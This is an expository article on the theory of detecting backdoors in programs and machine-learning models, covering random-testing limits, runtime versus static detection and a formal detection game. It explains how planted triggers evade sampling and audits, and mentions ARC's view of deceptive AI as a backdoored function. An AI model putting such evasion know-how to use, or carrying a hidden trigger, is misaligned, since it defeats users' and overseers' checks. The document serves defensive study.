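# Backdoors at random inputs and the limits of detecting them by sampling

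## Two functions that may differ at one hidden input

A backdoor is a change to a computer program, or to a trained machine-learning model, that leaves its outputs as they were on ordinary inputs and alters them on certain rare ones. The person who made the change knows which inputs those are, and the person who runs the program does not. Anyone who buys, downloads or outsources software has a reason to care about this. So do researchers who worry about AI systems that behave well in training and badly afterwards: ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats such a system as a function with a backdoor that ordinary training, rather than an enemy, put there. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research group in Berkeley.)

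In its simplest form, the problem involves two functions that agree on every input except one. Someone has one of these functions and must determine which it is, or decide whether the current input is the one where the functions differ.

### A program with one wrong answer

A program might take a 64-bit whole number and return 1 if the number is divisible by 7 and 0 otherwise. It has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Someone could replace it with a program that gives the same answer on every input except 7,587,485,201,176,637,855, where it returns 0 even though the number is divisible by 7.

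The *target*, $f$, is the program the user wanted. The *altered function*, $f^*$, is the program that replaced it, and the *trigger*, $x^*$, is the input at which the two differ. Papers on the subject mostly call them the "original function" and the "backdoored function". The attacker is the person who made the swap, and the tester, or "defender" in the papers, is the person who has to detect it.

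How much the swap matters in daily use depends on which inputs turn up. The *input distribution*, $D$, assigns each input its probability, and the *disagreement rate*, ε, is the probability that the two functions differ on a random input from $D$:

$$\varepsilon = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right]$$

If all inputs are equally likely (the uniform distribution), ε is $2^{-64}$ here, or about $5.4 \times 10^{-20}$. For the same two programs, ε can be very different under another distribution. If one customer's data contain the number above once in every thousand records, ε is 1/1000, and someone will probably notice within the day. If the data never contain it, ε is zero, and that customer could run the altered program forever without harm.

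Intel's early Pentium chips had an accidental flaw of this kind, because their division unit lacked five entries in a lookup table. Intel estimated that the unit gave wrong results for about one in nine billion operand pairs, a rate of $1.14 \times 10^{-10}$. The failing pairs were unevenly distributed, so this rate applied only to operands picked at random. It was about two billion times higher than the rate in the 64-bit example.

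If a function has few enough possible inputs, the tester can try them all. The test code of the programming language Rust includes a test that tries every bit pattern of a 32-bit floating-point number, which takes about an hour. In a comment, the developers describe the same test as infeasible for any larger type. At that pace, $2^{64}$ inputs would take $2^{32}$ hours, or roughly 490,000 years.

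*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the classifier on held-out cases and finds its accuracy fine, because the inputs that trigger the backdoor hardly ever occur in such data. The company can then sell applicants a small edit to their application, perhaps to the last few bits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval. This classifier has a great many triggers, one close to every ordinary application, but together they make up a negligible share of the distribution. A single trigger is the extreme case and the easiest to calculate with.

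The functions in the example have only two possible outputs, as in most of the theory. A tester can still handle a longer output by reading it one bit at a time, as ARC suggests for language models.

### Two questions for the tester

*Static detection* means deciding whether someone has altered a function, without being given a particular input to check. *Runtime detection*, which ARC calls "dynamic" detection, means deciding whether a given input is the function's trigger. Practical work on language models has much the same division. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts defences into those that examine the model and those that examine the input.

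A reliable static test is enough on its own when the tester can refuse the function, because a program that passes has no triggers and nobody needs to watch it afterwards. It is also the only option for someone who won't be present when the inputs arrive, such as a manufacturer about to burn the program into a million chips. In practice, however, the program under test keeps changing. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecGuard* that an audit certifies one version of a model at one time, and the operator may load a new version next week. A bad result also tends to leave the operator with only two choices, trusting the whole model or throwing it away.

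A larger difficulty is that static detection can be infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors for certain simple neural networks that no efficient algorithm can detect, even given all the weights and the training data, provided that some standard cryptographic problems are as hard as people believe. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a construction for which no algorithm, however slow, can tell the honest model from the altered one.

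This is why Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the tester an input as well as a function in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the paper behind most of the theory that follows. They argue that runtime detection is sufficient when the attacker has only one opportunity to make changes. After the attacker's last change, the tester can wrap the delivered program in a check that withholds the answer to any suspicious input. Whether a trigger exists among the other inputs then matters little, because the check will be in place if it ever arrives. Wen and colleagues observe that the trigger must arrive for the attacker to gain anything. However, an attacker who can make further changes could tamper with the check.

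Running a runtime test on every input could in principle turn it into a static test, but this would take 490,000 years and produce too many false alarms. A runtime test that wrongly flags one ordinary input in a billion would work very well in daily use, but over all $2^{64}$ inputs it would raise about 18 billion false alarms alongside the single true one.

Other tasks are closely related to these two. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies how to reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. It distinguishes this from detecting that a backdoor exists, producing one working trigger, and removing the behaviour without understanding it. Success at one of these tasks does not necessarily mean success at the others.

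### What the tester has to work with

The weakest resource is a supply of random labelled examples, which are inputs from $D$ paired with answers. If the answers come from the target, a single mismatch with the function being tested proves that function wrong. Christiano and colleagues give their tester only examples labelled by the function being tested, so no example can show a mismatch, and the tester learns only how that function usually behaves. These examples are still useful because an altered function usually behaves just like the target.

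A tester with *black-box access* can run the function on inputs of their own choosing and see what comes out, but cannot look inside. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a tester of this sort, someone who has downloaded a language model from a public repository and can only send it text and read the replies, with no training data and no idea what the trigger words might be. (In such a case the weights would normally sit on the user's own disk, so what the user lacks is presumably the means to make sense of them.)

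*White-box access* means having the function's full description, its code or weights. It includes everything that black-box access offers, since anyone with the code can run it. How much more it offers depends on what the tester wants to find out. One construction in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper adds to a classifier a procedure that checks the input for a valid digital signature and takes over the output if it finds one. A tester who reads the code may well spot this procedure, because the basic version doesn't hide it, and so learn that the function has triggers. But producing a trigger would require forging a signature, which is infeasible without the attacker's key.

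A *reference copy* is a trusted copy of the target that the tester can run. It makes runtime detection trivial, since the tester can run both programs on the suspect input and compare their answers. It helps much less with static detection, because the tester must still find the trigger to see a difference.

Someone who has a trusted copy of exactly the right program would usually just use it. Real reference copies tend to be slower, or smaller and cruder, than the function they stand in for, and often none exists. *ConfGuard* (2025) raises this objection to CleanGen, an earlier runtime defence for language models that requires a completely clean second model with the same vocabulary of word fragments.

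Wen and colleagues make do with a rough reference that many services already run. To save time, a small "draft" model proposes the next few word fragments and the large model accepts or rejects them. As long as the draft is clean, it will not anticipate what the large model does when a trigger appears, so the acceptance rate should fall. They prove a lower bound on the fall:

$$\text{fall in acceptance rate} \;\geq\; \mathrm{TV}(p_c, p_t) - 2\,\mathrm{TV}(p_c, q)$$

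Here $p_c$ and $p_t$ are the large model's probabilities for the next fragment in clean and in triggered operation, and $q$ is the draft's. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. If the trigger shifts the large model by 0.9 and the draft normally differs from it by 0.3, the rate must fall by at least 0.3. If the draft normally differs by 0.5, the bound is negative and does not guarantee a fall, though the rate may still fall. With a perfect reference copy, the second term is zero and the rate falls by the full size of the trigger's shift.

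A *suspect input* turns a static problem into a runtime one. In the 64-bit example, it reduces the number of inputs to check from $2^{64}$ to one, without requiring access to the code.

The last source of information is the training record, which exists only for learned functions and includes the data, the procedure, the random numbers and any secret the builder used. An incomplete record may be of little use. In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who checks everything else will find nothing wrong. Kaneko shows that a tester can do better if the attacker planted the backdoor only through the labels of training examples. The tester can then recover an approximation of the trigger rule by running the same training procedure, provided they know that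 procedure, have the weights and hold as many labelled observations of the rule as the attacker used. Kaneko's proof assumes the tester already has these observations and does not address how to get them.

The tests differ widely in how much of this they require.

| Test | Question it addresses | What the tester must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at random | Static | Random inputs with the target's answers, or a reference copy |
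| Relearning the function | Runtime | Suspect input; random examples with the answers of the function at hand |
| Querying related inputs | Runtime | Suspect input; free choice of queries |
| Following how the output is computed | Runtime | Suspect input; code or weights |
| Using the training record | Which inputs are triggers | Weights; training procedure; labelled observations of the trigger rule |
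| Estimating the chance of a rare output | Static | Code or weights; a description of the input distribution |
| Searching a language model for triggers | Static | Queries or weights, depending on the method |

More access does not always make a better test possible. For decision trees (programs that answer through a chain of yes-or-no checks on single bits) under the uniform distribution, Christiano and colleagues give a runtime test that needs no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast runtime test works for general programs of moderate size, even if the tester has the code, the suspect input and as many examples as it has time to read.

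### Why the trigger is random

An attacker who can choose the trigger will often pick a meaningful one. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk on the work with Christiano, Hilton (2024) mentions a secret password as the trigger for a language model. A tester can try to guess such triggers, and for the 64-bit program would naturally start with zero, the largest number, and dates written as digits.

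In the theory, the trigger is chosen at random. In the 64-bit example it is equally likely to be any of the $2^{64}$ inputs, so no search order is better than any other, and knowing the attacker's habits doesn't help the tester. But the random choice also constrains the attacker, who must have a way of altering the function that works at whichever input is chosen. Christiano and colleagues identify this constraint as what makes defence possible at all.

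## Testing at random, and what a clean result shows

A tester with a reference copy can draw $m$ inputs independently from $D$, run both the function being tested and the reference copy on each input, and compare the answers. The run is *clean* if all $m$ pairs of answers agree. How strongly a clean run suggests that the function is unaltered depends on how often an altered function would also produce one.

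### How many tests it takes

One draw misses the disagreement with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The draws are independent, so all $m$ of them miss it with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \;\leq\; e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

To bring this chance down to a chosen level δ, the tester needs about $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ draws. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and $\ln 20$ is 2.996, so the tester needs roughly $3/\varepsilon$ draws. Raising confidence to 99% takes $4.6/\varepsilon$ draws, and 99.9% takes $6.9/\varepsilon$, which is still less than two and a half times the number for 95%. The trigger's rarity has a much larger effect, because a trigger ten times rarer takes ten times as many draws.

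Doctors use the same formula in reverse and call it the rule of three. If none of $n$ patients has had a complication, they can be 95% confident that its probability is at most $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) takes the rule from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and derives it by solving $(1-\text{risk})^n = 0.05$. Hanley and Lippman-Hand give the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses again. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the risk is at most 1.8%, with 95% confidence. The old agent's known risk was 0.15%, so 167 clean cases cannot rule out that the new agent is twelve times as dangerous.

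The 95% means that if the true rate were above $3/n$, fewer than 5% of such series of tests would come out clean. It is not the probability that the rate is below $3/n$, which also depends on what one had reason to believe before testing.

For the cases in the previous section, the numbers come out as follows.

| Case | Disagreement rate | Random tests for 95% confidence | Time at a billion tests a second |
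|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who meets the trigger once in 1,000 records | $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 3 microseconds |
| Pentium division flaw, random operands | $1.14 \times 10^{-10}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 26 seconds |
| Altered 64-bit program, all inputs equally likely | $5.4 \times 10^{-20}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 1,750 years |

A billion tests a second is about 840 times the pace of the Rust test, but it is still too slow for the 64-bit program. Trying every input once would take 584 years at that rate, and random testing is even slower because it repeats inputs. After $2^{64}$ random draws, the tester has seen many inputs several times and missed about 37% of them.

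### Reading the same samples more cleverly

Neither a better statistical method nor a machine-learning model trained on the samples can get more information from them than a plain comparison does, and the proof is short.

Give the tester every advantage. Suppose they know both $f$ and $f^*$ completely and only have to decide which of the two labelled a list of $m$ random inputs. Now draw the inputs once and label them twice, first with $f$ and then with $f^*$. The two lists are identical unless at least one of the inputs falls where the functions differ, and this happens with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $m\varepsilon$. The total variation distance between the two distributions of lists can't exceed the probability that lists drawn together in this way come out different. So

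$$\mathrm{TV}\left(P_f^m, P_{f^*}^m\right) \;\leq\; m\varepsilon$$

where $P_f^m$ and $P_{f^*}^m$ are the distributions of the labelled lists. If the two functions are equally likely beforehand, the best possible decision rule is right with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}$, and therefore at most $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}m\varepsilon$. With a million samples and a disagreement rate of one in a billion, $m\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the best test is right at most 50.05% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

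The plain comparison reaches this optimum. A tester who answers "altered" after any mismatch and "target" otherwise does as well as one who knows $f^*$ in full. But the bound covers only what a tester can learn from the samples. Some methods use the code or weights to estimate probabilities far below $1/m$ without ever observing the event.

### Choosing the queries

A tester with black-box access can choose each input based on all the earlier answers instead of drawing at random, but this helps very little in finding a hidden point. The same approach works well in twenty questions, where each answer can halve the number of possibilities.

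Let the trigger be equally likely to be any of $N$ inputs, and take a tester who follows a fixed strategy and never asks the same thing twice. Until a query hits the trigger, every answer is the one the target would have given, so the tester learns from it only that the trigger is somewhere else. The strategy therefore leads to the same sequence of queries wherever the trigger is, up to the moment of the hit. One could write that sequence down in advance. The trigger is among its first $q$ entries with probability

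$$\frac{q}{N}$$

A tester who makes random choices along the way is picking at random among fixed strategies. Each of these succeeds with probability $q/N$, so the tester does too.

The tester's only gain over random sampling is avoiding repeated queries. For the 64-bit program, 95% confidence takes 555 years of distinct queries instead of 1,750 years of random ones. The argument assumes that an attacker can change the function at one input and leave the rest alone. This isn't possible in every class of functions; for example, two different polynomials of low degree must differ at many points.

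A quantum computer can query many inputs in superposition. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) shows that its chance of success after $k$ queries grows as about $4k^2/N$ while $k$ is small, and that no quantum algorithm can gain more than this quadratic factor. It still needs on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ queries, or about four billion for 64-bit inputs.

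### What a clean run does to belief

Suppose the tester thinks, before testing, that there is a 1% chance that someone has altered the function, and that the alteration would have a known disagreement rate ε. An unaltered function always gives a clean run, while an altered one does so with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{altered} \mid \text{clean}]}{\Pr[\text{unaltered} \mid \text{clean}]} \;=\; (1-\varepsilon)^m \cdot \frac{\Pr[\text{altered}]}{\Pr[\text{unaltered}]}$$

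With a million clean tests and ε at one in a billion, the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is 0.999, and the probability of a backdoor falls from 1% to 0.999%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 2.3 billion clean tests, and lowering it to one in a million would take about 9.2 billion.

In practice the tester doesn't know ε, so the starting belief, or prior, has to cover a range of values. After a clean run, the result depends heavily on this prior, as Winkler and colleagues show with the 167 patients. They compare several standard priors meant to express no opinion. For the same data, the upper 95% limit on the risk ranges from 1.8% down to values arbitrarily close to zero. They then derive a prior from what doctors would know, with an expected risk equal to the old agent's 0.15% and 95% certainty that the risk is below 0.75%. With this prior, the upper limit after 167 clean cases is 0.11% and the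 expected risk is 0.022%.

A tester looking for a backdoor has a harder problem than doctors looking for side effects of a contrast agent, because an attacker can adjust the disagreement rate to the size of the test. An attacker who expects a million tests can make the rate far smaller than one in a million. A sensible prior should therefore put nearly all its weight on two possibilities, that the function is unaltered and that the alteration is too rare for the test to find. A clean run is almost equally likely under both, so it barely changes their relative probability.

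Using the upper limit as a precaution can also mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, which would put the chance that she had the disorder below 2%. Using a considered prior for the false-positive rate, Winkler and colleagues put that chance at 5.3%. Similarly, if a runtime check raises its first alarm after 13,000 quiet inputs, anyone who assumes the highest false-alarm rate consistent with that record will underestimate the chance that the flagged input is a real trigger.

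What a clean run does support is a forecast about ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, and an observer who starts with no particular opinion about its failure rate. For that observer, the chance that the program runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

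$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

The chance of another clean stretch as long as the first is therefore one half. If we count inputs instead of hours, a user who has seen a million clean tests and plans to run the function a thousand times faces a risk of about 0.1%. That is good enough for many purposes. But the estimate assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests, and that nobody who knows the trigger can supply it. The bank with the backdoored loan classifier meets neither condition, because the applicants who bought the secret write their own applications.

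### The same arithmetic in aircraft software

Engineers who certify safety-critical software faced these limits with accidental faults. A common requirement for a critical system on a civil aircraft is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this leaves a chance of about 0.1 that one such failure will occur somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

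Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long one would have to test a program to confirm a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission. They used the model above, in which every input has the same chance of causing a failure. A program that just meets the requirement runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours before it fails. Waiting for one failure would therefore take an average of 1,141,550 years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000. One failure is also too few for a sound decision. Keeping the risk of rejecting a good program to 5% and the risk of accepting one ten times worse to 1% requires three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

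They also examine two ways around the problem. The first is to record how the failure rate drops as programmers find and fix bugs, and to extrapolate the trend. For one program with published data, the failure rate would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

A second approach is to have separate teams write versions of the program and use the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But independence is a claim about very rare events, so confirming it takes as much testing as the original problem. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Those failures came from honest mistakes,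 which tend to cluster on difficult inputs. A trigger planted at random in one version is unlikely to appear in another, so a second supplier's program may be a better reference copy against an attacker than against ordinary bugs, unless the attacker has reached both suppliers.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion using Bayesian analysis. An observer with no prior opinion needs $10^9$ hours of failure-free running before a median time to failure of $10^9$ hours becomes credible. An observer with a favorable prior opinion can need fewer hours, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one of their examples, an observer starts out giving the program a 46% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and after 1,000 failure-free hours gives it a 50% chance of running for another million. Faults this rare also occur without anyone planting them. In data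 from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Neither pair of authors has a better test. Butler and Finelli see two choices, to lower the requirement to a level that testing can confirm or to give up confirming it by experiment, and they like neither. Littlewood and Strigini would rather design systems so that no single program has to be more reliable than testing can confirm. They recommend simple designs, safety functions in small separate subsystems, and monitors as independent as possible of the main system. They cite British nuclear guidelines, which never allow a safety case to assume that software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. This advice also applies well to backdoors, because limiting the damage that one wrong answer can do is useful whether or not there is a trigger. Littlewood and Strigini also thought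 that formal proof might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they knew of no problem to which this applied.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stand by their basic message but deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. How much one can show depends on the system and on how many tests one can run, and faster computers have raised that number considerably. At ten inputs a second, the requirement that Butler and Finelli studied comes to $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ failures per input. The rule of three then requires about $10^{15}$ tests, which would take 3.4 million years at the program's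 normal pace. If flight software could run at a billion tests a second, they would take less than two weeks. Confidence would then be limited by whether the test equipment works and can recognise a wrong answer.

### How a clean result misleads

The most serious mistake is to test on one distribution and use the function on another. If no input is more than $C$ times as likely in use as it was in testing, the disagreement rate in use is at most $C$ times the rate in testing. This guarantee is useful when $C$ is 2 or 10. But for the customer who meets the trigger once in a thousand records, tests on uniformly random 64-bit numbers give a $C$ of about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$, which makes the guarantee useless. Littlewood and Strigini note that even without an attacker, the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to predict one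 site's figure from another's. If a program has memory, its behaviour also depends on the whole history of inputs, so a test that restarts the program before each input will never find a trigger that consists of three particular records in a row.

Testers often report "no failures" without saying how many tests they ran. Eypasch and colleagues looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. When they applied the rule of three, the highest risk compatible with these records ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. A useful report gives the number of tests, the distribution they came from and the disagreement rate they exclude. For the 64-bit program, a million clean tests on uniform inputs exclude rates above three in a million at 95% confidence, but up to 55 trillion inputs could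 still have wrong answers.

Finally, the procedure depends on the reference copy. Without one, the tester could draw the trigger, see the program return 0, and not realize that the answer is wrong. Division by 7 is easy to check by other means, but Butler and Finelli warn that judging whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it. An imperfect reference also produces false mismatches. Suppose it errs on one input in a million, and the tester is looking for a disagreement rate of one in a billion. Three billion tests will produce, on average, about 3,000 mismatches caused by the reference's errors and three real ones, and someone has to tell them apart. For a loan classifier or a language model, there is usually no independent standard to settle each case, and a wrong answer at the trigger looks like any other answer.

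## Settling who chooses the target, the altered function and the trigger

A tester without a reference copy cannot compare outputs, but may still have the function's code and one suspect input. Whether these are enough to detect a backdoor depends on who chose the target, the altered function and the trigger, and in what order. Swapping the order of two choices can reduce the tester from near certainty to random guessing, even for very simple functions. Christiano and colleagues fix one order in their detection game, and their results apply only to that order.

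### The detection game

The game starts with a class of functions, $\mathcal{F}$, such as all programs up to a certain length. Each function takes $n$ bits and returns 0 or 1. The tester commits to a method before play begins, and the attacker knows what it is.

1. The attacker picks an input distribution $D$ and a target $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A random draw from $D$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
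3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and picks an altered function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, and on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from $D$.
4. A fair coin decides what the tester receives, which is either the target with a fresh random input from $D$ or the altered function with its trigger.
5. The tester accepts, meaning "target and ordinary input", or rejects, meaning "altered function and trigger".

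The tester has the full description of the function they receive and can draw random inputs from $D$ labelled by that function. They do not know whether the coin selected the target or the altered function, and they have no reference copy of the target. If the coin selected the altered function, they never see the target.

The tester wins by answering correctly, and also wins regardless of the answer if the coin selects an altered function that breaks the rules of step 3. The second condition matters for classes in which any two functions differ on many inputs. One example is the class of functions that output whether the number of 1s among some chosen bits is odd. When all inputs are equally likely, any two different functions in this class disagree on exactly half of them. The attacker therefore has no legal alteration for any ε below one half, so a tester who always accepts wins every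 game.

A class is *ε-defendable with confidence* $1-\delta$ if some method satisfies

$$\min_{D,\,f}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x^* \sim D}\left[\,\min_{f^*}\; \Pr[\text{tester wins}]\,\right] \;\geq\; 1-\delta$$

The two minimums represent an attacker who has unlimited computing time and always makes the most damaging choice. The probability is taken over the tester's random numbers, so the attacker can't base that choice on them.

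Guessing wins half the games, so a confidence of one half is worthless. A method with high confidence can still raise many false alarms, because confidence averages two kinds of error. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) note for a similar test that an average error of δ guarantees only that each kind of error is at most 2δ. A method that wins 99% of games could therefore flag 2% of ordinary inputs, or 20,000 a day for a service that handles a million a day. Pichler and colleagues also found that researchers had evaluated almost all published defences only on backdoored models, without reporting how often the defences flag clean ones.

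The game extends to functions with numerical outputs. Christiano and colleagues suggest requiring that $f$ and $f^*$ have a mean squared difference of at most ε and differ by at least 1 at the trigger.

### What each choice gives the attacker

Choosing $D$ lets the attacker put all the probability on inputs where the class is most flexible. Suppose the class can produce every possible pattern of answers on some set of 101 inputs, and ε is 1/1000. The attacker gives 100 of these inputs a probability of 1/1000 each and gives the last one the remaining 0.9. The attacker sets the target's answers on the hundred inputs by tossing coins and, if the trigger is one of the hundred, flips the answer at the trigger.

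A list of random coin tosses is still random after one entry is flipped, so the tester can only guess when the suspect input is one of the hundred, which happens in one game out of ten. When the trigger is the last input, the attacker cannot make any allowed change, because changing the answer on an input of probability 0.9 would far exceed ε. The tester therefore wins at most 95% of games. If all $2^{64}$ inputs were equally likely, the same hundred would almost never come up. Christiano and colleagues use this construction to prove a general limit that depends on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which a class of functions can produce every pattern of answers.

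An attacker who chooses the target can pick one in which an alteration won't stand out, such as the list of coin tosses. Another is a target whose code the attacker has already scrambled, so that the scrambled code of the altered function looks no different from that of the original.

An attacker who chooses the altered function after the trigger is drawn can tailor it to that trigger, and doesn't need one function that works for every trigger that could have been drawn.

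The attacker chooses the target $f$ without knowing the trigger $x^*$. Because the trigger and the fresh ordinary input are drawn from the same distribution after $f$ is fixed, pairing $f$ with either input gives the same distribution. The tester's task is therefore equivalent to distinguishing $(f, x^*)$ from $(f^*, x^*)$. The input is the same in both pairs, but the attacker knew it only when choosing $f^*$, so the tester is looking for signs that the function was chosen with that input in mind.

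It also follows that the input alone gives no evidence of whether the function was altered. If the attacker always has a legal alteration, a test that checks for unusual inputs and ignores the function is right exactly half the time.

### Functions that are 1 at a single input

Christiano and colleagues show why the order matters with a small class of functions. For each input $a$, the class contains the function $\mathbb{1}_a$, which returns 1 at $a$ and 0 elsewhere. With $n = 10$, there are 1,024 equally likely inputs and 1,024 functions. Two different functions $\mathbb{1}_a$ and $\mathbb{1}_b$ disagree only at $a$ and $b$, so every alteration has a disagreement rate of 2/1024, or about 0.2%. The example assumes ε is at least that large.

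Suppose the attacker may choose the target *after* seeing the trigger $x^*$, and the draw gives, say, 0110100111. The attacker takes $f = \mathbb{1}_{x^*}$, the function that is 1 at exactly this input, draws another input $b$ at random, and takes $f^* = \mathbb{1}_b$. At the trigger, the target returns 1 and the altered function returns 0, so the alteration is allowed. But it removes a special case from the target instead of inserting one.

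The tester receives one of two pairs:

- $(\mathbb{1}_{x^*}, x)$, a function whose special input is uniformly random, together with an unrelated random input;
- $(\mathbb{1}_b, x^*)$, which is also a function whose special input is uniformly random, together with an unrelated random input.

Each of the $1024 \times 1024$ possible combinations has probability 1/1,048,576 in both cases. (Once in 1,024 games $b$ happens to equal $x^*$. The attacker then keeps $f^*$ and picks some other target at random, which leaves these probabilities unchanged.) If a method accepts with probability $q$ in one case, it accepts with probability $q$ in the other, so the tester wins with probability

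$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Even unlimited computing power would not improve on this. Yet the class has a VC dimension of 1, the lowest possible for a class with more than one function, because every function in it returns 1 on at most one input.

Now let the attacker choose the target $f = \mathbb{1}_a$ *before* the draw, and let the tester reject whenever the function returns 1 at the suspect input. If the trigger is any input other than $a$, the target returns 0 there, so the altered function has to return 1. Only one function in the class does that, $\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$, and the tester correctly rejects it. The attacker escapes only if the trigger happens to be $a$, which has probability 1/1024. When the tester receives the target with a fresh input, the function returns 0 and the tester correctly accepts, unless the input happens to be $a$, which again has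 probability 1/1024. The tester wins with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1024}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1024}\right) = 1 - 2^{-10} \approx 99.9\%$$

For general $n$, the result is $1 - 2^{-n}$. If the attacker picks $a$ at random, no tester can exceed this figure, because an output of 1 is then $2^n - 1$ times as likely to come from a trigger as from an ordinary input, and the reverse is true for an output of 0. For $n = 10$, the ratio is 1,023.

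Removing a special case works only if the target already has one at the trigger. An attacker who commits to the target first would need luck for that, but outside the game it may not take luck. For example, a payment program might refuse a single card number because a bank has reported the card stolen. A thief who wants the program to accept that number could move the refusal to a number that nobody uses. The result would look just like a sound program with one blocked card. Anyone whose function contains deliberate rare exceptions, such as blocklists or emergency codes, should therefore not assume that the trigger is unrelated to the target.

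Rejecting every 1 also relies on the uniform distribution. If the attacker puts half the probability on $a$, the target returns 1 on half of all ordinary inputs, and the tester wrongly rejects each time. The attacker then has no legal alteration, since every other function in the class disagrees with the target at $a$. The tester therefore wins whenever the coin selects the altered function, and wins 75% of all games.

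The tester can use the labelled examples to fix the rule. If a legally altered function returns 1 at its trigger, it returns 1 nowhere else, and the trigger has probability at most ε. So the tester should accept if the function returns 1 on a share of inputs greater than ε. A tester who knew that share exactly would win with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ under any distribution.

### Public targets and triggers that the attacker picks

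If everyone knows the target in advance, the tester has a reference copy and wins every game, for any class, even if the attacker picks the trigger. The tester in the detection game must therefore commit to a method before the attacker picks $f$, so that the method can't contain a copy of the target.

At the other extreme, the attacker picks the trigger as well as both functions. ARC explains that the tester then generally can't do better than chance, because the attacker can find two functions that agree on most inputs, either of which could be the target, and use an input where they disagree as the trigger. If the tester received that input whether it was given the target or the altered function, the attacker could toss a coin to decide which function to call the target, and the tester would see each function equally often as the target and as the altered function.

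In the detection game, however, the target comes with a fresh random input, so if the attacker always used the same trigger, the tester could recognize and reject it. The attacker avoids this by privately drawing a trigger from $D$ and then choosing a target to suit it. With functions that are 1 at a single input, this is the same as the removal strategy, and the tester's chance of winning is again one half.

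| Who chooses, with $n = 10$ and uniform inputs | Tester's best chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows the target in advance | 100% |
| Attacker picks the target, then chance picks the trigger | 99.9% |
| Chance picks the trigger, then attacker picks the target | 50% |
| Attacker picks the target and the trigger | 50% |

### When the attacker has too much freedom

In most real cases, the attacker doesn't choose the function $f$ that the user wanted. ARC acknowledges this and calls letting the attacker choose $f$ a worst-case assumption, made because we may not be able to assume much about the real target. It treats the choice of $D$ the same way.

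Assuming that the attacker chooses the target weakens negative results but not positive ones. A method that beats every attacker also works for whatever target the user has. But proving that a class is not defendable shows only that it contains some targets in which alterations are undetectable, and the user's target may not be among them.

Letting the attacker choose the target can make the largest possible difference. Take the class of all functions on 10-bit numbers, each of which is a table of 1,024 answers, with uniform inputs and ε equal to 1/1024. The attacker fills the target's table with coin tosses and flips the answer at the trigger. The tester is then right only half the time, so fixing the target first doesn't help if the class is too flexible.

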